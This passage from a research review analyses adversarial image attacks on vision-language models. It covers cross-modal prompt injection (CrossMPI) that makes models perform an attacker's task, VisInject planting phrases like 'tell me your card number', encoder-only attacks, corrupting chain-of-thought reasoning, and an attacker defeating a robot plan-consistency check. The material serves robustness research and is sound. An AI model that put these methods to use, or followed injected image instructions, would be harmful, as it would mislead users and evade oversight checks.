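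Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues attribute the differences between models to the share of near-null directions. Gemma 3 fits this explanation, with the lowest share and the smallest gain, but LLaVA-1.5 has a slightly higher share than Qwen2.5-VL and a much smaller gain. The count also treats a matrix with one near-null direction the same as a matrix with hundreds. Three models are too few to establish a trend.

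The evidence for the mechanism itself is better. One rival attack has no spectral term, but it still moved the vectors towards the bottom directions in the feed-forward networks. On Qwen2.5-VL, steering the vectors towards the top directions instead did only minor damage. However, the movement did not appear in the attention layers, so the account doesn't explain how text comes to draw on altered patches. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues chose the layers by testing each one on a small set of images and keeping those where the attack worked best, so some of the gain may come from that selection.

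### Targeting the layers where image and question meet

If image and question combine in the middle of the decoder, an attacker might do best by aiming there. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* with an attack called CrossMPI. It aims to make the model carry out a different task while the user's words stay the same. A user might ask whether any cutlery is visible, and the model would name a sheep, as if asked which animal is in the picture.

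To find the layers, they showed a model photographs of five dog breeds with the question "What is the animal in the picture?" At every layer, they trained a small classifier to name the breed from the vector of the last input token. They then froze the classifiers and changed the question. Some new prompts changed only the instruction or the sentence structure, such as "Tell me the animal in the picture." Others replaced "animal" with "plant", or asked about something unrelated, such as the colour of the sky.

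A layer counted as fusion-critical if its classifier kept working when only the wording changed but lost accuracy when the task changed. In such a layer, the image information in the vector depends on what the user wants to know. These layers were 13 to 15 in MiniGPT4-vicuna, 12 to 14 in MiniGPT4-llama2, 14 to 16 in InstructBLIP and 16 to 18 in BLIVA. In MiniGPT4-vicuna, the classifiers' accuracy in these layers fell by about 25% with one of the substituted words. The selection used five dog breeds and a single starting question, though the layers fall within or close to the range in *V-SEAM*.

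The attack then brings the vectors in these layers close to those that the attacker's own question and image would produce:

L = Σ ‖Hˡ(q, x + δ) − Hˡ(q*, x*)‖², summed over the selected layers l

Here q is the user's question, q* and x* are the attacker's question and image, and Hˡ stands for the vectors at layer l. The attacker minimises L together with two other terms, one that makes the target words more probable and one that discourages fine-grained noise. With the perturbation limited to 16/255, the altered images made the models follow the attacker's task in an average of 66% of cases across three datasets and six target models, using the best surrogate for each target.

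Choosing the right layers contributed little to this result. When Yang and colleagues made the images on MiniGPT4-llama2 and tested them on four other models, success rates ranged from 89% to 96% with the fusion-critical layers. Rates were 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points lower with layers 1 to 3, and 0.5 to 2.9 points lower with layers 30 to 32. The usual margin of error for a rate near 90% measured on 500 images is about 2.6 points either way.

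The residual stream may explain this, because a change forced into an early layer carries on into the middle ones, and an attack can match the target's vectors in the final layers only by altering what earlier layers pass on. Every version also included the term for the target words, which already pushed it to change the middle layers. The probing identifies where a model combines its inputs, but an attacker can do nearly as well without this information.

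### Disrupting an answer and planting a chosen one

An attack can change a model's answer without making it say what the attacker wanted. Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, measured these two outcomes separately. They first trained a noise-like image to make two to four open models produce a chosen phrase in response to 60 harmless questions. A separate network, AnyAttack, then converted this image into a perturbation of at most 16/255 and added it to an ordinary picture. They used seven phrases, including "visit www.example.com" and "tell me your card number", and seven pictures, which included photographs and screenshots.

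The comparison covered 6,615 pairs of answers from before and after the attack. A text-similarity program classified 66.4% of the answers as disrupted, while a judge model that compared meaning classified 46.6% as substantially or completely changed. Content related to the attacker's phrase appeared in 50 answers (0.76%), and the phrase itself appeared in 2 (0.03%).

In one of those two cases, Qwen2.5-VL described a screenshot of Python code as a web browser and included the attacker's address. More often, only the general subject of the attacker's phrase appeared in the answer. After an attack with the card-number phrase, another model described a shipping bill as a payment receipt and invented an account number and bank details.

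Disrupting an answer is easier than planting a phrase in it, because many different changes to the final vector lower the probability of the right words, while a planted phrase needs the right change at every token. If an attack got each of eight tokens right half the time, independently, the whole phrase would appear in 0.4% of answers. The two-step method makes planting a phrase even harder, because AnyAttack works from CLIP's description of the training image, which captures the image's subject better than its exact wording.

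The 0.03% figure therefore applies only to this method and is not a general limit on planting text. When attackers optimised the image directly against one model, as in the previous section and in *Attention Hijacking*, they often obtained the exact sentence they wanted. Still, the gap shows that we can't use a success rate that counts any change in the answer to judge how often an attacker gets a chosen statement.

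The overall disruption rate also hides a split between models. The similarity program counted 99% to 100% of the answers from Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-VL as disrupted, and none of the 2,205 from BLIP-2. This is surprising, because BLIP-2 was one of the models used to train the original image. Liu and Lao suggest three causes:

- AnyAttack may have removed the part of the signal that affects BLIP-2, since its developers did not tune it for that design.
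- BLIP-2 takes smaller images, so each of its pixels averages four of the original ones and smooths out fine patterns. Its 32 queries then compress what remains.
- During training, BLIP-2's gradients may have been too weak beside those of the other models to influence the image.

They conclude that such a bottleneck may already provide substantial protection, but the results of Yang and colleagues make this unlikely as a general rule. Images that Yang's group made on another model, with the same budget of 16/255, led BLIP-2 to follow the attacker's task in 81% to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset. A simpler attack that only matched CLIP's features reached 89% on one of the three datasets.

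Yang and colleagues also optimised their images to survive scaling and blur, so the loss of fine patterns may still explain part of the difference. A fault in how the test passed images to BLIP-2 could also produce a rate of exactly zero. Liu and Lao propose showing BLIP-2 the original noise-like image directly, without AnyAttack, but did not run the experiment. If the answers changed, the conversion step would be the likely cause of the zero rate.

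## Is the outcome decided in the vision encoder or in the language model?

An attack can change the vision encoder's output without changing the answer, and researchers disagree about which part of the model determines whether an attack succeeds. It may be the encoder, if attacks succeed whenever they move the visual tokens far enough in the right direction. The language model may instead determine the outcome by amplifying a change for one image and cancelling an equally large change for another.

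### Attacks that use only the encoder

Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, altered images using only gradients from CLIP's encoder. Their attack minimizes the cosine similarity between the patch vectors of the altered image and those of the original. It uses no question, correct answer or decoder weights. They tested it on OpenFlamingo-9B and the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of LLaVA-1.5, which are all built on this encoder. The table gives average scores, with 500 altered images per dataset. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches those written by people, and can exceed 100.

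| Task | Measure | Unaltered | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing photographs (COCO) | CIDEr | 104.8 | 9.8 | 5.8 |
| Reading text in photographs (TextVQA) | Accuracy, % | 33.3 | 12.9 | 8.1 |
| Answering general questions (VQAv2) | Accuracy, % | 66.2 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Saying whether an object is present (POPE) | F1, % | 78.1 | 51.9 | 49.0 |

At 4/255, each of the three models lost 94% to 95% of its captioning score, even though OpenFlamingo combines image and text through cross-attention and LLaVA through concatenation. This suggests that neither the decoder nor the fusion design made much difference here.

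The attack has to target the vectors that the decoder receives. CLIP also produces a class token, a single summary vector that LLaVA doesn't use. When Mei and colleagues attacked only this token, LLaVA-1.5-7B's captioning score was 25.5, compared with 7.1 when they attacked the patch vectors.

They also offer a proof that the change survives the projector. For a projector with a single matrix W,

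‖ΔH‖ ≥ σ_min(W) · ‖ΔZ‖

where σ_min is the matrix's smallest singular value. They measured about 0.597 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, far above the near-null values in the spectral account. However, the bound doesn't strictly apply to LLaVA-1.5's two-layer projector, and it concerns only the size of the change, not its direction.

Accuracy on general questions fell by only 45%. Mei and colleagues suggest that the decoder relies more on the question in this task. The answer tokens' average attention to the question was 0.47, compared with 0.35 for captioning, while their attention to the image was 0.08, compared with 0.10. Guessing probably also explains part of the result, because a model that can't use the image can still get many yes-or-no questions right but can't guess a caption.

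An attacker with access to the decoder can do more damage. On TextVQA, a strong attack through the whole of LLaVA-1.5-7B reduced accuracy to zero, while the encoder-only attack left it at about 10%. On captioning, the encoder-only attack reduced the score to 7.1, compared with 13.1 for an ordinary full-model attack and 3.1 for the strong one. The encoder-only attack took 8.5 hours on the captioning images, a fifth of the strong attack's time.

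Zini and colleagues tested untargeted and targeted versions of their encoder-only attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In the targeted version, each photograph had a second, randomly chosen photograph as its target. A judge model compared one-sentence descriptions. An untargeted attack succeeded if the new description differed in meaning from the original, and a targeted attack succeeded if it matched the target photograph. The perturbation budgets were large, from 0.05 to 0.20 of the pixel range (about 13/255 to 51/255).

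| Model | Untargeted, ε = 0.05 | Targeted, ε = 0.05 | Targeted, ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9.2% | 25.0% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26.4% | 29.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

Zini and colleagues report no control with random noise, so some of the untargeted successes may be due to the size of the perturbation alone. In the targeted attacks, Phi-3.5-Vision nearly always changed its description but hardly ever gave the one the attacker chose. We would need to know how close its encoder's output came to the target to tell whether the encoder or the decoder prevented the attack from succeeding.

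### Replacing the encoder

Encoder-only attacks show that damaging the visual tokens is enough to ruin an answer, but not that the encoder determines how well a model resists attack. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested the encoder's role more directly by building versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B with different encoders and attacking each one through the full model.

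One encoder was the standard CLIP. FARE is a CLIP encoder that its developers fine-tuned on attacked images while keeping its output close to the original. AdvXLCLIP-L has the same size as CLIP, but its developers used attacked images throughout its training on image-text pairs from the web. The captioning scores on COCO were:

| Encoder | Unaltered | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
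| CLIP | 121.3 | 12.9 | 1.6 |
| FARE | 108.7 | 67.2 | 17.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.3 | 102.3 | 53.1 |

Each version used the same type of decoder and the same training procedure, so the encoder most likely caused these differences. The projector and decoder may also have contributed, because they adapted to their encoder during training.

Malik and colleagues also did the reverse, keeping the encoder fixed and training the projector and decoder on attacked images. With the standard CLIP encoder, this lowered the average captioning score on unaltered images from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under the stronger attack was zero. With AdvXLCLIP-L, the same training raised the score under that attack slightly, from 41.6 to 43.5. In these tests, using a better encoder improved resistance far more than retraining the decoder did.

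Text-in-image attacks may be different. *SCAM* (2025) compares two encoders on photographs containing misleading words. Accuracy dropped by 65% with OpenAI's CLIP and by only 25% with a version trained on other data, but a LLaVA model built on the second encoder was no more robust to the words than one built on OpenAI's CLIP. The test used one small decoder and no tuning. Still, a model has to read words to answer many ordinary questions, so an encoder that passes them on accurately isn't necessarily the cause of the error.

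### Reading the decoder layer by layer

Arokiaraj and colleagues argue that the decoder determines the outcome. They attacked 200 COCO photographs with a budget of 16/255, trying to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B write "A coconut." The attack ran for 500 steps against the encoder alone, then for 500 steps with the question and the target caption included.

To follow the attack through the model, they used a technique called the logit lens. It takes the decoder's final steps, which normally turn the last layer's vector into word probabilities, and applies them to a vector from an earlier layer:

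pˡ = softmax(E · norm(hˡ))

Here norm is the model's final rescaling step, hˡ is the layer's vector, and E is the output matrix. The result is roughly the word the model would produce if decoding stopped at that layer. *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* (2026) also applies the lens to visual tokens and treats the top-ranked word for each token as its meaning.

Arokiaraj and colleagues recorded the rank of "coconut" among the model's 152,064 tokens, where rank 1 is the most probable. They called an image susceptible if the loss in the encoder stage fell below 0.5 and the word later appeared in the model's answer. If the loss fell below 0.5 but the word did not appear, they put the image in a "gap" group. They classed all images with a higher loss as resistant. In the table, the ranks for clean images are the ranks under attack minus the reported shifts.

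| Group | Images measured | Rank at the projector, clean → attacked | Rank at the last decoder layer, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | 38 | 14,438 → 8,714 | 18,978 → 15,224 |
| Gap | 9 | 12,532 → 10,258 | 20,404 → 17,172 |
| Resistant | 50 of 153 | 12,190 → 8,571 | 18,207 → 19,787 |

At the projector, the attack moved every group towards the target, "coconut". In the decoder, the susceptible images stayed closer to the target than their clean versions. The resistant images were also closer at first, but from around layers 15 to 18 of 28 they were further away than their clean versions. Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the encoder corrupts all images to a similar degree, while the decoder amplifies the corruption in some and suppresses it in others. They suggest that feed-forward networks at this depth reintroduce the model's language-based expectations, but did not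 test this.

### Why these ranks don't settle the question

The encoder loss already separates the resistant images from the rest, so the groups differed before they reached the decoder. A difference between them in the decoder may therefore come from the earlier difference in the encoder. The projector measurements also suggest this. The shift was 5,724 places for susceptible images and 3,619 for resistant ones, and a simple classifier could tell the groups apart from the projector's output with an AUC of 0.858, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Arokiaraj and colleagues acknowledge that this score may be partly circular.

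The same problem affects their explanation of why the attack fails on some subjects. Between 50% and 67% of truck and train images were susceptible, but no bird or bed images were. They attribute this to the decoder's stronger expectations about simple, familiar scenes. The cause could just as well be that the encoder's vectors for birds are harder to move towards "coconut".

"Amplified" is also a doubtful description of the susceptible group, whose shift shrank from 5,724 places at the projector to 3,754 at the last layer. The shift grew only in the gap group, where the attack failed to produce the word, rising from 2,274 places to 3,232. The gap group is the fairest comparison for the susceptible group because both had a low encoder loss. At the last layer, the two groups' shifts differ by only 522 places, but nine images are too few for a firm conclusion.

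An average rank of 15,224 is also far too low for the model to output a word, yet "coconut" appeared in the answers for all 38 susceptible images, so these ranks can't describe the step at which the model wrote it. Arokiaraj and colleagues applied the lens both to visual tokens and to the position that generates the answer, but don't specify which one the last-layer figures describe. If the figures describe visual tokens, they have no direct bearing on the answer, because nothing later in the model uses the last-layer vectors of those tokens.

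Another measurement probably contains an error. With "A" already in place as the first word, "coconut" had a rank of exactly 3,488 for all 200 images, clean or attacked. Different photographs should change the probabilities at least slightly, and with them the rank. The attack did change the probability of "A", so the most likely explanation is that the image didn't enter the calculation for the second word. Arokiaraj and colleagues instead interpret the constant rank as a fixed property of the model that no perturbation can overcome.

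The constant rank also conflicts with their report that the loss for the target caption fell close to zero. A token at rank 3,488 has a probability of at most 1/3,488, so its loss is at least 8.2. Averaged over the caption's three tokens, the loss would be at least 2.7 even if the model predicted the other two perfectly.

Arokiaraj and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and limited to one model and one target caption. The decoder may still suppress some attacks. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) similarly found that ordinary noise, blur and snow affected the models' final answers less than their intermediate representations. But the rank measurements don't show that the decoder, rather than the encoder, determines which attacks succeed.

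### Changing the vectors inside the model

Researchers can use activation patching to test whether a part of the model causes an answer: they replace that part's output and see whether the answer changes. *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) describes three runs: one with the original image, one with a corrupted image, and one with the corrupted image in which a chosen part's output is replaced with its output from the original run.

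In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination*, Liu and colleagues measured the effect as

indirect effect = Δ(patched) − Δ(corrupted)

where Δ is the log-odds of the right answer against the wrong one. Suppose Δ is +4 with the original image, −2 with the corrupted image and +1 after restoring the output of one attention layer. The indirect effect of that layer is 3, half of the total difference of 6.

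They applied this to five VLMs, using questions about objects that were not in the picture, and corrupted the image by adding strong random noise to the visual tokens. Some components, mostly in the middle and later layers, had larger indirect effects when the model answered correctly. Others, mostly in early layers and near both ends of the decoder, had larger effects when it named an absent object. Turning down the output of this second group reduced such errors by 40% to 76% and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. For LLaVA, the rate of these errors fell only from 5.0% to 3.0%. Turning down randomly chosen components brought no consistent improvement, so the benefit depended on which components were turned down.

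When the model was wrong, restoring the components that normally support the right answer pushed it towards the wrong one. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that these components had come to carry the model's false expectation. But the reversal is partly a result of the method, because the restored values come from the run with the original image, in which the model had already given the wrong answer.

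In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) showed ten VLMs objects in colours that conflict with expectation, such as a blue banana, and asked for the colour. A simple classifier could recover the colour shown from early decoder layers about equally well whether the model went on to answer "blue" or "yellow". The encoder had therefore passed on the colour, and the failure happened later.

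They then patched nine of the models, replacing the vectors at one decoder layer of the blue-banana run with those from a yellow-banana run. When they replaced every token's vector, 60% to 84% of the answers changed to the usual colour. Replacing everything at one layer continues the yellow-banana run from there, so this result doesn't locate the decision. Replacing the vectors for one type of token at a time is more informative. Replacing only those for image tokens changed 51% to 84% of the answers, while replacing only those for text tokens changed 0% to 2%.

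In the same study, the logit lens was a poor guide to where an intervention would work. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues added a vector meant to strengthen the visual evidence at different depths of InternVL2. Adding it at layer 26, near the point where the lens showed "blue" overtaking "yellow", raised accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points, compared with up to 3.8 points at layer 3. The crossover that Arokiaraj and colleagues saw around layers 15 to 18 might likewise result from something that happened in earlier layers.

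Both patching studies provide causal evidence that the decoder can override correct visual information, but neither used adversarial images, so they don't show that this happens under attack. When the image shows a blue banana, the visual tokens contain the right answer and the decoder fails to use it. An attack may instead put false information into those tokens or destroy the true information, and then the decoder may have nothing correct to use. Liu and colleagues did add random noise, but that is a poor substitute for an optimised perturbation.

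### An experiment that could decide it

Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran the closest existing experiment in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*. They took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly with a clear photograph and wrongly with a blurred, noisy or dark one. They kept the damaged photograph as the input but replaced the image tokens' values with those from the clear photograph, at one decoder layer at a time. Across seven models, this corrected 92% to 100% of the answers at the first layer tested, but only 0% to 2% at the last.

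The effect of restoring the image tokens fell below half of its starting level at about layer 10 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5 and layer 14 of 28 in Qwen2-VL. By then the text tokens had taken in enough information to determine the answer. In the five models that Bhutani and colleagues checked, the logit lens could still extract information from the internal vectors at later layers, where restoring the image tokens no longer worked, so information can remain readable where it no longer affects the answer.

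Qwen2.5-VL-7B also has 28 layers. If it works like Qwen2-VL, layers 15 to 18 come after the point where the image tokens lose most of their influence. However, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched Qwen2-VL at layer 18 and found that patching only the image tokens still changed 57% of the answers, while patching only the text tokens changed none. The different tasks may explain this disagreement, so the point of transfer isn't settled even for unattacked images.

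Repeating the restoration on adversarial images would be useful, but restoring every visual token at the decoder's input would prove little. In a model that uses concatenation, doing so recreates the clean run exactly, so the original answer must return. To settle the question, an experiment would have to show why some attacks fail even after corrupting the encoder's output.

Researchers could sort attacked images by the model's answer instead of by encoder loss, then pair each successful attack with a failed one whose visual tokens had moved equally far towards the target. For each pair, they would add the change in visual tokens from the successful attack to the clean visual tokens of the image where the attack failed. If the target word now appeared in the answer, the direction of the change had decided the outcome, and the encoder would be responsible. If the attack still failed, the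 decoder must have responded differently to the same change because of what else the picture contained.

Patching could also test the proposed suppression in layers 15 to 18. In a failed attack, researchers would replace the attention and feed-forward outputs in these layers with those from the clean run. This would remove the layers' reaction to the attack while leaving the altered visual tokens in place. If these layers suppress the target, the target word should become more probable, and the same replacement in randomly chosen layers should have less effect. Arokiaraj and colleagues planned patching experiments on these layers, but their software could not run them on Qwen2.5-VL.

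## Does step-by-step reasoning correct the error or build on it?

Many recent VLMs write a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. The altered image stays in the input, and each step depends on it and on everything already written. A longer chain gives the model more chances to detect a conflict between the text and the image. Ten steps that each had an independent 10% chance of exposing a false observation would catch it 65% of the time, but the steps aren't independent. A false observation in the first step becomes part of the input for all the others, and the most likely continuation often agrees with it.

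### A false premise followed by valid reasoning

Suppose an attacker alters the X-ray of a patient with healthy lungs, and the model reasons as follows:

1. The left costophrenic angle (the corner between the diaphragm and the ribs) looks blunted.
2. Blunting of this angle usually means that fluid has collected around the lung.
3. The patient therefore probably has a pleural effusion.

Only step 1 is false. Step 2 is general medical knowledge and step 3 follows from the other two, so the model can write both without looking at the image again. Rechecking the logic would not reveal the error. The model would have to compare step 1 with the X-ray again, and the perturbation may then produce the same false observation.

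We can write the model's accuracy under attack as

accuracy = (1 − f) · a + f · r

where f is the share of cases in which the attack produces a false observation, a is the accuracy when the observations are true, and r is the recovery rate, the share of false observations after which the model still answers correctly. If f is 80% and a is 95%, accuracy is 19% with no recovery and 59% with a recovery rate of 50%. Reasoning can therefore help by making a false observation harder to produce or by raising the recovery rate.

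### Attacks on written reasoning

*Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test on open models. The models answered multiple-choice questions about photographs and were told to write at least three sentences of reasoning before choosing. The attacks used PGD, with changes to each pixel value limited to 16/255. One attack targeted only the letter of the answer, and another targeted the reasoning as well. A third, the "stop-reasoning" attack, made the model skip the reasoning and give a wrong letter. The table shows accuracy under attack on A-OKVQA, a set of common-sense questions.

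| Model | No reasoning, attack on letter | Reasoning, attack on letter | Reasoning, attack on both | Reasoning suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.74% | 36.22% | 21.88% | 12.02% |
| MiniGPT4-7B | 0.76% | 16.06% | 29.06% | 2.87% |
| OpenFlamingo-9B | 3.52% | 11.14% | 10.79% | 4.95% |

Chain of thought gave LLaVA substantial protection, but an attacker who planned for it could remove most of the benefit. The comparison also favours chain of thought, because Wang and colleagues attacked only questions that the model had answered correctly when it reasoned step by step. Without reasoning or an attack, LLaVA answered 92% of its questions correctly, and OpenFlamingo only 35% of its own. Under the letter attack, OpenFlamingo kept about a tenth of its unattacked accuracy whether it reasoned or not.

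Part of LLaVA's gain may also come from a weakness in the attack. To save time, the software held the reasoning text fixed when calculating gradients and updated it only every ten steps, so it may often have optimised the letter for a chain of thought that the model would no longer write. Suppressing the reasoning avoids this problem.

In 98% of the successful attacks on LLaVA's answer letter, the written reasoning also changed, although the attack had not targeted it. One model described a panda as "a black and white photograph of a bison" and then chose "bison". Another attack targeted both the reasoning and the answer. In a sample of 100 of its cases per model, answers tended to stay correct when only incidental words in the reasoning had changed, and successful attacks usually changed facts that the answer depended on. This suggests that the false text caused the wrong answer, but the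 altered image could instead have caused both.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, separated these two explanations by swapping the reasoning between clean and attacked versions of the same images. They had Qwen2.5-VL-7B reason about both versions, then paired each image with the reasoning from the other. The attack budget was 4/255, and each of the three benchmarks supplied 100 to 150 questions.

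| Benchmark | Clean image, clean reasoning | Clean image, attacked reasoning | Attacked image, clean reasoning | Attacked image, attacked reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP | 72.7% | 31.3% | 40.0% | 9.3% |
| MMStar | 56.0% | 24.0% | 52.0% | 18.0% |
| V* | 42.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 8.0% |

Restoring the clean reasoning while keeping the attacked image recovered 48% to 89% of the lost accuracy, compared with only 16% to 50% when the clean image was restored and the attacked reasoning was kept. On MMStar, nearly all of the loss came through the reasoning text. On the other two benchmarks, the altered image also affected the answer directly.

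The model may simply have produced these figures by copying an answer already stated in the reasoning. Even so, including a clean image in the input often failed to correct the text. This is the best direct evidence that a model can build on an error an attack put into its reasoning, though it comes from one fairly old model.

Chen and colleagues also tested three models built on Qwen2.5-VL that reason partly in vectors instead of words. Swapping these vectors between clean and attacked images had little effect on accuracy. One of the models, LVR, scored 72% on clean V* images even with zeros in place of the vectors, and below 1% under attack. The attack targeted the model's preferred answer just before this reasoning began, and the vectors had too little influence on the answer to correct that preference.

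### Planting one false observation

An adversarial image corrupts the visual evidence and the reasoning together. To study the reasoning alone, *Seeing Is Not Checking* (Lyu, Shi and Wang, 2026) left the image unaltered and inserted a false sentence at the start of the chain of thought, such as one giving the wrong colour for a cap. The model then continued freely. The study tested ten open reasoning models, including several from 2026, on 3,000 questions. For each model, it counted only the questions the model answered correctly both with no inserted sentence and with a true one.

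On photographs, the models recovered from the false sentence and answered correctly 50% of the time on average, and they gave the answer it implied in 46% of cases. When the opening sentence was neutral, they kept 94% of their correct answers, so inserting text was not itself the problem. The models recovered only 47.5% of the time even on questions where they had originally given the right answer with a probability above 99%, so uncertainty about the picture doesn't explain the failures either.

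Recovery rates varied widely, from 16% for ERNIE-4.5-VL to 84% for Gemma-4-26B. In the earlier formula, with f at 80% and a at 95%, these rates would give overall accuracies of 32% and 86%. Recovery would probably be lower under a real attack, which would also alter the image the model needs to correct the error.

Lyu and colleagues also replaced each photograph with a written description that contained the true fact. Average recovery rose to 86%, so most of the models could correct a false sentence in their own reasoning, but they did so much less reliably when the evidence was visual. Recovery from images was higher for charts (69%) and for mathematics problems shown as pictures (78%). A false number often conflicts with the other numbers or produces an odd result, whereas a wrong colour is usually as plausible as the right one.

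The source of the false sentence also mattered. When Lyu and colleagues moved it from the chain of thought to the user's message, recovery on photographs rose from 17% to 64% for Kimi-VL but fell from 84% to 37% for Gemma-4-26B. A test with misleading prompts therefore can't measure how well a model corrects its own reasoning.

The models seldom treated the sentence as possibly false. Even among the chains that recovered, more than half used the true fact without mentioning the false one. A lack of attention to the image did not cause the failures. In chains that ended in the false answer, attention to the image was at least 74% as strong as in chains that recovered, and doubling the attention weights on the image changed recovery by less than five percentage points.

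Adding the sentence "Let me check this condition against the image" raised recovery on photographs by 2 to 15 percentage points, but it also made some models reject true statements. With the sentence added, Qwen3.6-35B answered correctly only 80% of the time after a true statement about a chart.

Training was more effective. Fine-tuning InternVL3.5-8B on examples that corrected a false opening sentence raised its recovery rate from 61% to 88% across the three types of question. A version trained on the same questions with true opening sentences reached 70%. The images were still unaltered, so the result doesn't show that such training helps against PGD.

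### Longer reasoning on attacked images

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (January 2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI reported that more reasoning made models harder to attack. They showed a version of OpenAI's o1 model the images that Dong and colleagues had optimised to mislead Bard. The more computation o1 spent on reasoning, the more images it classified correctly. But it also did better on the unaltered versions, so part of the gain may have been general improvement. At the highest level of reasoning, the images still misled o1 in 39% of cases, down from 46%, even though nobody had adapted them to that model.

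McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, used the same 200 images to test whether the benefit depends on the encoder. They compared three versions of LLaVA-1.5: one with the standard encoder, one with the FARE encoder from the previous section, and Delta2, whose developers used attacked images to train both the encoder and the full model.

| Version of LLaVA-1.5 | Attacked images, no reasoning | Attacked images, with reasoning |
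|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2 | 62.0% | 73.0% |

McDonald and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps once a model has some basic resistance to attacks, because only the gains for FARE and Delta2 passed their strict significance test. But the standard version's gain of 6.5 percentage points is not much smaller than FARE's 9.5, and 200 images are too few to establish a difference between the two. Results from two larger models without training to resist attacks fit their conclusion better. Reasoning raised accuracy from 27% to 27.5% for Llama 3.2 Vision (90 billion weights) and from 13% to 18% for Qwen2.5-VL (72 billion).

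A corrupted observation limits what reasoning can do. In one example, the ordinary version of the reasoning model InternVL 3.5 was given an attacked picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. It wrote that the snout was absent and chose the wrong label. A version with an encoder more resistant to attacks mentioned the snout 28 times and classified the beetle correctly.

In another test, McDonald and colleagues had LLaVA describe an attacked picture of a water bird and passed only the description to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. LLaVA described it as an abstract picture of a person swimming, and Claude chose "seashore" whether it did a little thinking or a lot. More reasoning could not recover the bird because Claude had only LLaVA's description to work from.

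Tests on newer models show no sign that longer reasoning protects against altered images. *RedPhys* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on 400 cases with reasoning off, at a medium level and at a high level. The average output grew from 76 tokens to about 2,000, but the success rate of one image attack rose only from 53.1% to 53.4%, and that of another from 47.2% to 48.3%. Without any attack, the model's error rate was about 31%. Reasoning increased the success rate of prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions for the model to follow, from 54.6% to 66.5%. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) found that high-effort reasoning raised the success rate of a transfer attack on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 64% to 70%.

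### Robots that reason before they act

A vision-language-action model takes an image and an instruction and outputs robot movements instead of an answer. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) compared three of these models on simulated tasks, such as placing a tomato sauce container in a basket. OpenVLA-OFT does not reason, DeepThinkVLA writes a plan, and RD-VLA passes its internal vectors through the same layers 12 times. The table gives the share of tasks completed. FGSM takes a single large step along the gradient and is a weaker attack than PGD. Both had a budget of 8/255.

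| Condition | No reasoning | Written reasoning | Latent reasoning loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.5% | 93.0% | 89.2% |
| Random noise | 89.0% | 92.7% | 14.8% |
| FGSM | 83.5% | 55.8% | 65.2% (transferred) |
| PGD | 18.2% | 49.8% | 0.0% |

Under PGD, the model with written reasoning did best by a wide margin. The reasoning may not be the reason, because the models also differ in size (7, 3 and 0.5 billion weights), training and how they produce movements. DeepThinkVLA, for example, chooses movements from a fixed set of tokens, so a small internal change may not alter the movement it chooses. The top two models also switched places under the weaker attack.

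Trinh and colleagues then switched off DeepThinkVLA's reasoning under random noise. Success differed by only 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.35). But the large advantage appeared under PGD, so repeating the comparison under PGD would test the effect of the reasoning much more directly.

The latent loop's weakness doesn't come from errors accumulating over more passes. Going from 8 to 12 passes increased the perturbation's effect on the robot's movements by only 0.5%. The effect would have roughly doubled if every pass multiplied the error, as Trinh and colleagues first expected. The attack also reduced success to zero with 4, 8 or 12 passes. These results are weak evidence about written reasoning, where each step adds new text to the input.

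### Whether the written steps reveal the error

If an error passes through the written reasoning, a person or a program might be able to find it there. Trinh and colleagues tested this with an automatic check on DeepThinkVLA's plans. When they replaced the object in the plan with a random one, the check detected the change almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.996. But an attacker who knew about the check could put the right object's name back into the corrupted plan, which lowered the AUC to 0.493, about chance. This attack still reduced the robot's success as much as the random swap did.

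The check also performed poorly on altered images, with an AUC of at most 0.692 at any FGSM strength. Trinh and colleagues explain that the plan and the movement depend on the same corrupted visual information, so they change together and remain consistent. The check's design may also contribute. They describe it as a test of consistency between plan and action, but its score compares the plan with the user's instruction, so it can overlook cases where the plan names the right object and the arm misses it.

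Similar problems appear in VLMs that answer questions. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied five open models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They added misleading captions or began the chain of thought with a false statement, then used a judge model to check whether the reasoning's conclusion matched the final answer.

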